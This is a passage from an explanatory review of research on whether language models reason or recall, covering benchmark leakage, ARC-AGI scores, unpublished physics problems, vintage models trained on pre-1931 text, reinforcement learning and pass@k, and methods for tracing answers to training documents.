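Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 questions to describe key people and things instead of naming them. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the models kept about four-fifths of their margin over guessing. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, which they attribute to leakage. But science and mathematics had the most leaked questions, and accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points. The overall drop is also uncertain, since their averages by subject put it at 11.5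 points instead of 7.0.

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, got 29.2% of the original questions right, although its developer had reported about 91% on MMLU. It also restored none of the missing words in 513 attempts, while the other models restored at least half. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how their software read R1's answers seems more likely.

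Their most striking figure comes from the fill-in tests. On average, the models restored either the exact word missing from a question or at least half the words of a missing wrong answer option for 72.5% of the questions. However, a reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and wrong options tend to follow a pattern. The models restored a wrong option word for word only 14.2% of the time. Without the same test on newly written questions, we can't tell how much of the 72.5% is recall and how much is good guessing.

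Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used the idea that recall fails abruptly. When they slightly garbled a Shakespeare poem that GPT-4o had memorised, its attempts to complete the poem collapsed. With a BBC text too recent to be in its training data, its attempts got worse gradually. To apply this to programming, they garbled each prompt in small steps, collected three answers at each step, and averaged the quality of the answers, m. Their measure is the largest fall between one step and the next:

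sensitivity = max over j of (m_j − m_{j+1})

If quality falls from 0.9 to 0.85, then 0.3, then 0.25, the sensitivity is 0.55, which suggests recall. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.7, then 0.5, then 0.3, the sensitivity is only 0.2.

They tested eight open models on 19 sets of programming tasks. StarCoder was trained on APPS, a set of coding problems, and its sensitivity there reached 0.8, so the measure can detect a known leak. QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most sets. Researchers had long suspected leakage particularly in Defects4J, which contains real bugs in Java programs, and CVEFixes, which contains security flaws. Yet sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-fixing sets, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes.

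Djiré and colleagues conclude that the models may be generalising on those two sets. But a low sensitivity score can also come from a model that calls every program unsafe, which scores zero because it gives the same answer however garbled the prompt is. The researchers acknowledge that a high score can also mean that a model knows too little to cope with variations. Leakage thus seems to explain much of some models' performance on some tests but much less of the average MMLU score, and knowing that a test is public is weak evidence of how much leakage contributed to its results.

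### The ARC-AGI grid puzzles

François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests so that solvers would have no answers to recall. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In each pair, a hidden rule, such as filling in the holes in every shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

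Chollet thought this measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned skills. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the answer to one doesn't reveal the answer to another, and each gives too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, and two human testers scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

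Language models did very badly on the test for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. The program that won a 2020 competition reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before" in GPT models, but also that OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raised the possibility that o3's success showed the test's limits rather than the model's intelligence.

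ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes to solve one. ARC Prize reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% by December 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% by June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

ARC Prize suspects that practice on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its design paper for the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and, in its reasoning, correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt hadn't mentioned the test or its colour code, so Gemini must have learned the code in training. A developer can give a model much more practice by having it invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over.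 This doesn't leak the answers, because the model still has to solve new puzzles in the official test. But Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for practice, so by that definition a high score after such training is weaker evidence of intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, without being told either, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level. Its claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

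The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h/a)², capped slightly above the human level

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and ARC Prize stops it at five times as many, which gives 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so passing only that level with the most actions allowed gives about 0.27%. The leading models, which scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026, had hardly got past the introductory levels.

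Scores then rose very quickly. The table's standard-set-up figures for the two November models come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who published them that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The other figures come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
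| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A set-up, or harness, is the software that passes information between the model and the game. After each action, ARC Prize's standard set-up keeps only the notes the model chose to write and discards the rest of its reasoning. In August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that discarding this reasoning had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. OpenAI's own software keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize replied that every company's models should face the same conditions, but it now publishes results from both kinds of set-up.

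The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the AGI era based on the higher score. But the memory features contain no information about the games, and they make the comparison with people fairer, because ARC Prize's human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. The features had the largest effect at the low reasoning setting, where ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 98.0% with them and 17.5% without them. Astra's main difficulty in the standard set-up was therefore keeping track of what it had learned.

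A set-up built for particular games, however, can contain the builders' strategies, so ARC Prize excludes such results from its official scores. With one set-up designed by researchers at Duke, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another.

Better memory features can't explain why scores in the standard set-up rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. Part of the earlier rise may have come from a change in the instructions, since ARC Prize began explicitly inviting models to carry notes forward around the time it published *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The main alternative explanation to better general reasoning is training on similar games. ARC Prize released 25 public games in March, and a developer could have generated thousands more like them. The private games mostly use different mechanics, so a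 model can't recall their solutions, but it could have practised exploring small grid worlds.

Practice on one format doesn't always carry over to another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which use grid puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. The leading models do well on all three, either because they reason more generally or because they practised on both grid puzzles and games. ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing public and private scores, but this check is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the design paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. A better test would use a kind of game that nobody had seen before the model was released.

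Chollet's position has shifted. In the design paper, he and his co-authors argued that reasoning models work only in fields that their training covers well and where software can check the answers. ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but Astra needed 51.7% fewer per level than the median human tester. In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not AGI. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes Chollet as saying he expected the test to last about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. It lasted about half that long, which fits his remark that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted.

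Astra's efficiency depends on how it is measured. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize says its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as the test of open-ended innovation. In such a test, the designers might not hide a goal, and the system would have to find a worthwhile one itself.

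### Unpublished calculations in physics

Questions from working scientists can also be new to a model, and they resemble paid research more than games do. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems for *TheoPhysEval*. As far as they knew, nobody had published the answers, which are numbers that are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 27.

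The experimenters at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. Astra therefore can't have copied these answers from the official solutions. Faulty answer keys are a wider problem in this field, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found broken evaluations when experts re-graded existing tests. The one problem Astra failed, which no other model solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the problem's solution depends on a play on the wording.

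Recall of published physics still matters a lot. Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems without web access, even though many required formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the research literature. Many contributors had made their problems by changing something in a paper they had published. One such problem required the solver to adapt a paper's equations for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, then solve them numerically. An author of the original paper needed about a day for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as one would expect if language models only match patterns, but Astra made the necessary changes.

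Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, but only when it had web access. It used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the prompt, so finding a close match made its answer worse.

The answers were unpublished, so the agents are unlikely to have recalled them, although some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems and may have exposed the solutions. The agents could still have recalled the methods. Chandra and colleagues call most of the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences in score mean little.

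A well-defined problem also leaves out much of a physicist's work, because someone has already chosen the theory, decided which question is interesting and turned it into a calculation with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents are poor at replacing an intractable problem with an easier, equally interesting one, and that the problems the agents invent dwell on dull details. They base this on experience and conversations, not an experiment. *PHYRD* (2026) tests a little more of this work by separating 63 problems that reproduce published results from 43 that change the theoretical conditions, though even those 43 specify what to change.

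## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Chandra and colleagues used unpublished physics problems, but they couldn't tell which methods were already in the models' training data. Researchers who train a model from scratch can tell, because they choose all of its training data. They can leave out one idea, test whether the model arrives at it anyway, and compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on text that includes the idea. The drawback is that few research groups can afford more than a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a leading model, which limits the scale of these experiments.

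A cheaper method is to disguise a known discovery and give it to an existing model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such a test on an open model with 20 billion parameters. The model saw two candidate theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted what was already known. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the theories kept their usual names, and in 48%, no better than guessing, after the experimenters replaced every name. It still picked relativity every time, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable even when its symbols are renamed. Renaming also lowered accuracy from 83% to 25% on two episodes that the experimenters had made up. The model can't have read the history of those, so the renaming must have done more than hide clues.

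### Models that have read only old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), which summarises a feature in *Nature*, reports that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test for such a model at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

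The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on everything published up to 1911 would therefore have read the idea that Zahavy regards as Einstein's jump. It would still have to find the equations that relate the curvature of spacetime to matter, but Zahavy already accepts that a model might manage this if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. Success would be a remarkable feat of physics, but it would refute Zahavy only if the training text stopped before 1907.

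In a stricter version, known as the Einstein test, the developers don't know in advance which discovery the system will have to make. Experts choose a breakthrough, collect the knowledge that preceded it, and direct the system to the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without stressing the facts that turned out to matter. The system can ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results if the instruments of the period could have produced them. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed, so a system could fail and still meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which only requires it to match a well-educated adult.

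The largest documented vintage model is the 13-billion-parameter talkie-1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans. In a separate experiment, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

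Levine and colleagues also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write Python. They put a few random Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. For the best answer, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie-1930 wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. But a model that copied the encoder and sometimes swapped an operator would also find this answer within 100 attempts.

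Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closer to Hassabis's proposal. For his project Machina Mirabilis, he trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations that later led to relativity and quantum theory. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta. Most of its other answers failed, and Science and Technology Daily describes them as plausible imitations of the style of old physics books.

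The reply about pulses is also less impressive than it sounds, because nineteenth-century books often discuss Isaac Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Einstein's proposal had a numerical consequence. If each quantum of light at frequency ν carries energy hν, and an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, then the fastest electrons leave with

E = hν − W

Brighter light should therefore release more electrons, but not faster ones. A model that derived this relation would have done much more than produce a suggestive phrase, and a marker could check the derivation without deciding how close "pulses" is to "quanta". Hla also prompted the model with Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating box. That is a large hint, because choosing to think about the box was arguably the hardest part of the discovery. Hla's later model, *GPT-1905*, has a more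 suitable cutoff for special relativity, since its roughly 40 billion training tokens include Lorentz's electron theory but stop just before Einstein's 1905 papers.

### Why small models fail and how larger ones could cheat

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They compared it with other models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. They also asked each vintage model about historical events. The table counts an event as recalled if the model showed some knowledge of it beyond what the question contained, even if it got the year wrong.

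| Model | Text up to | Parameters | School science | Events recalled, before cutoff | Events recalled, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 28.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | – | – |

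Talkie-1930 does no better than guessing on school science, so it was never likely to discover relativity, and its failure is very weak evidence about whether a much larger model could. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training it took about 2 × 10^22 operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, fifteen times as many, and even GPT-3 is no longer a good guide to the limits of language models. The fair control is a model of the same size trained on modern text. If that model has read physics textbooks and still can't derive Einstein's equations, the vintage model's failure may have nothing to do with whether it can form new ideas.

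In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to train a GPT-3-level model by the summer and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An October overview of the field by Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, still lists no larger successor to talkie-1930. A trillion tokens is a tenth of the text used to train a large modern model, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed.

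Success by a larger model would also be hard to interpret, because modern material can get into its training data. Old books often contain later additions, such as a modern introduction or a library's catalogue notes. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but talkie-1930 still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later training can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to rate talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the".

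To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. For each, they measured how much the description surprised the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

A 100-byte description to which the model gives a probability of 2^(−120) has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. The vintage models' average surprise rose around the cutoff date and stayed higher afterwards, while a modern model's remained fairly flat. This is good evidence that most later text is absent from the vintage models' training data, but a few leaked documents might barely change an average, so the recall questions were meant to detect them. TypewriterLM recalled only 0.6% of the later events, or about seven out of 1,168, but it also recalled only 20.3% of events from before the cutoff. If leaked events are equally hard to recall, about 3%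 of the later events may have been in its training text.

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks to library records, which often date a journal by the year it began. Volumes from decades later therefore passed the filter, and a model "from 1913" learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Liu had a worse problem with classical Chinese, because the digital collections don't give dates of publication. The training text for the first version of the model was supposed to end at 1840. A program dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, and it wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection, then searched for later text by looking for clues that the cleaning rules hadn't used. The search found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its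 1924 editor. Liu's tests on the finished model had revealed none of this. Testing a claim that a vintage model has rediscovered relativity will therefore require searching the training text itself. This will matter more as models grow, because larger models recall more of the leaked text.

### Models trained on invented data

Researchers can avoid leaks altogether by generating every training example themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this to find out whether written reasoning still works when problems differ from those in training. They trained very small transformers on strings of four letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves every letter one position to the left, with the first letter going to the end. The first turns FISH into SVFU,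 and the second turns SVFU into VFUS. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer, as a reasoning model does.

The models got essentially every answer right on combinations of operations they had practised, and almost none on new combinations of the same operations. They also failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Changing the format of the prompt lowered accuracy too. Because the two operations give the same result in either order, the models sometimes wrote out the wrong one first and still got the right answer. A little extra training on the new kind of problem fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that disappears outside the training data.

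Their models did behave as they describe, but the training data did little to encourage anything else. A model that sees only a few combinations can reduce its errors to zero by learning each one as a separate routine. Learning the two operations separately would help only if the combinations kept changing. Experiments with more varied data have had better results. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer on a long series of invented languages in which the meanings of words kept changing. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" an instruction to repeat the previous item three times. After a few examples in a new language, the network combined its words about as accurately as people did, and made some of the same kinds of error. It still failed on kinds of generalisation that its training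 hadn't included, such as producing much longer outputs.

Transformers have had the most trouble generalizing to inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits and got some of them to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. No model could do this by recalling sums or interpolating between them. However, it worked only when the experimenters wrote the digits in reverse order, labelled the positions, and chose a suitable way of encoding position in the network. Even then, two models with identical settings could perform very differently because they started from different random numbers. Transformers can therefore learn the general procedure from examples, but a good score on short sums doesn't guarantee that a particular model has done so.

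In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) got a less fragile result with school arithmetic. They generated problems with so many possible solution structures that their model, which was the size of GPT-2, couldn't have stored them all. It solved new problems almost perfectly and did well on problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Zhao and colleagues' models were also transformers that wrote out their steps, so the architecture alone can't explain why those models failed. The variety of the training data is a more likely cause, and commercial models are much closer to Ye and colleagues' model in that respect.

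Accurate predictions are still no guarantee that a model has found a simple underlying law. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets that obey Newton's laws. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

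F = G m₁m₂ / r²

with the same constant G everywhere. When the researchers adapted the model to predict forces, the formula that best described its predictions was wrong, and it was a different wrong formula for each group of planetary systems. This is what one would expect from a collection of local rules. The training had rewarded only accurate positions, and Science and Technology Daily reports that Mullainathan wants developers to judge such systems also by how simple their theories are and how much they explain. Kepler could predict orbits well, too, decades before Newton explained them.

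### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning may determine what a model can do with the text it was pretrained on. Sceptics argue that it only makes the model solve more often the problems it could already solve occasionally after pretraining. If they are right, reasoning models still have whatever limits come from imitating human text.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

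pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, nobody knows p. An experimenter makes n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and estimates pass@k as the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes a correct one. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Levine and colleagues' Python test used pass@100.

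A model's pass@k can rise at k = 1 and fall at large k. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is over 99%. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of the problems 95% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises to 57%, but pass@100 falls to 60%. Training has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

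Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared pretrained models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With enough attempts, often a few hundred, the pretrained models caught up and then solved more. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, one pretrained model solved every problem that its trained version solved, plus four more. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

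Lucky guesses could explain some of the pretrained models' success. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning for the hardest problems and found that most had at least one valid solution among the attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to check the reasoning in every attempt. When an attempt counted only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the competition problems even at large k. This result depends on how well the checking model detects bad reasoning, but it weakens the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing.

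Longer and more varied training also changes the outcome. For *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and smallest in areas it already knew well, such as competition mathematics. This may explain much of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested mathematics and programming. But the starting model had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so *ProRL* doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do with pretraining alone.

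Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the training more tightly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that change strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught an existing Llama model what each one did. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of the functions. The model improved at combinations of three or more, which it hadn't been trained on. It didn't improve in this way when they instead trained it on correct solutions to the same two-function problems, or when the reinforcement learning used only single functions. Reinforcement learning on the combined problems thus gave the model an ability to combine known operations, which Zhao and colleagues' models lacked.

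*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that controlled both pretraining and reinforcement learning by training small models from scratch on generated arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the problems were slightly harder than those the model could already solve. Training on easier problems only made success more reliable, and when the problems were too hard, no attempt earned a reward. The models could transfer their reasoning to a new kind of story only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of it. Both sides can therefore be right about their own experiments, since the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what pretraining left out and which problems the model is then trained on.

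The claim that a pretrained model already had an ability has a definite meaning only for a stated number of attempts. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained network would eventually write any proof. Suppose that a proof takes 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model will succeed about two times in three. The training has turned a proof that was practically out of reach into a routine one without adding anything new at any single step. AI systems proved open conjectures in 2026, but no outside researcher can sample the pretrained models behind them a million times to check whether those models could already produce the proofs.

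## Tracing answers to training documents and internal circuits

A model can produce the same text whether it recalls an answer or works it out. Researchers who have the model's training data can look for the documents that the answer depends on. If they also have the network, they can observe the computation that produces the answer and alter it partway through.

### Searching the training data for matching text

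The simplest way to trace an answer is to search for its words in the training data. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. They build a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The two entries that start with "an", ana and anana, are next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search. In a list of 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings.

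In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) sorted 5 trillion tokens in this way and built a language model that only looks up stored text. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of a passage that also occurs in the stored text, and predicts the token that came next there. They tested it with 360 billion stored tokens, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test passages. It predicted the next token of human-written text correctly 47% of the time, and over 75% when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but not at recalling facts.

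Recall can therefore account for a large part of next-token prediction. However, the program received the real human text before each prediction. If it had to write a page by itself, it would mostly copy stored passages, because every token it copies makes the match longer.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used the same kind of index to trace the answers of the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The tool highlights long or unusual runs of words in an answer that occur verbatim in any of 3.2 billion training documents. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. When an OLMo model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the tool found one step of the solution word for word in the data from later training:

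10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

This is the number of ways to choose four things from ten. The model could have recalled this number, but calculating it is a standard step, and recalling it doesn't solve the rest of the problem. The tool's developers warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer.

A search for exact matches can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables, where every new name interrupts a match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. If a model fills in a template with new names, its output can look more original than it is.

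### Influence functions

An influence function addresses causes more directly. It estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model for every document, which is far too expensive. The estimate for a document x and an answer y is

influence = ∇ log p_θ(y) · H⁻¹ ∇ log p_θ(x)

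As in the training formulas, ∇ log p_θ is the change to the model's internal numbers that most quickly makes a text more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves upwards as those numbers change. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

Suppose a model has only two internal numbers. Training on the document would change them by (3, 1), and the answer becomes more likely as they move in the direction (1, −2). Without H, the influence is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, so the document seems to make the answer more likely. If changes to the first number raise the training loss ten times as sharply as changes to the second, accounting for H reduces the first term from 3 to 0.3. The influence is then 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, and the document makes the answer less likely. For a model with 7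 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied such an approximation to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer.

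For the factual questions, at least one of the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they did find the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in lower-ranked documents in the sample.

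The most influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method instead. For every slope question, the larger model's top 100 included code or mathematics for calculating

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, even when the numbers in them differed. Documents' influence was mostly uncorrelated between factual questions, and between control questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning.

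Both sides of the debate can cite this study. It counts against the view that models only look up answers, since the models drew on the same documents for problems with different numbers. But a sceptic can reply that those documents already contained the method, so the models may still be unable to find a method that nobody has published. Tests on school mathematics can't settle that question. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasoning might depend on rare documents outside their sample. They think this is unlikely for sums with such small numbers, and don't claim that the reasoning is robust.

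Influence functions are only useful if the model actually learned from the documents they rank highly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining small models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, leaving out sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then looked at cases where the model trained on all the text succeeded and the retrained one failed. The removed sentences had presumably made the difference, so influence functions should have ranked them highly.

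For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search. At most 35% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it. Many of the others were still relevant because they mentioned one half or used a related construction. Facts were also hard to remove. In the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

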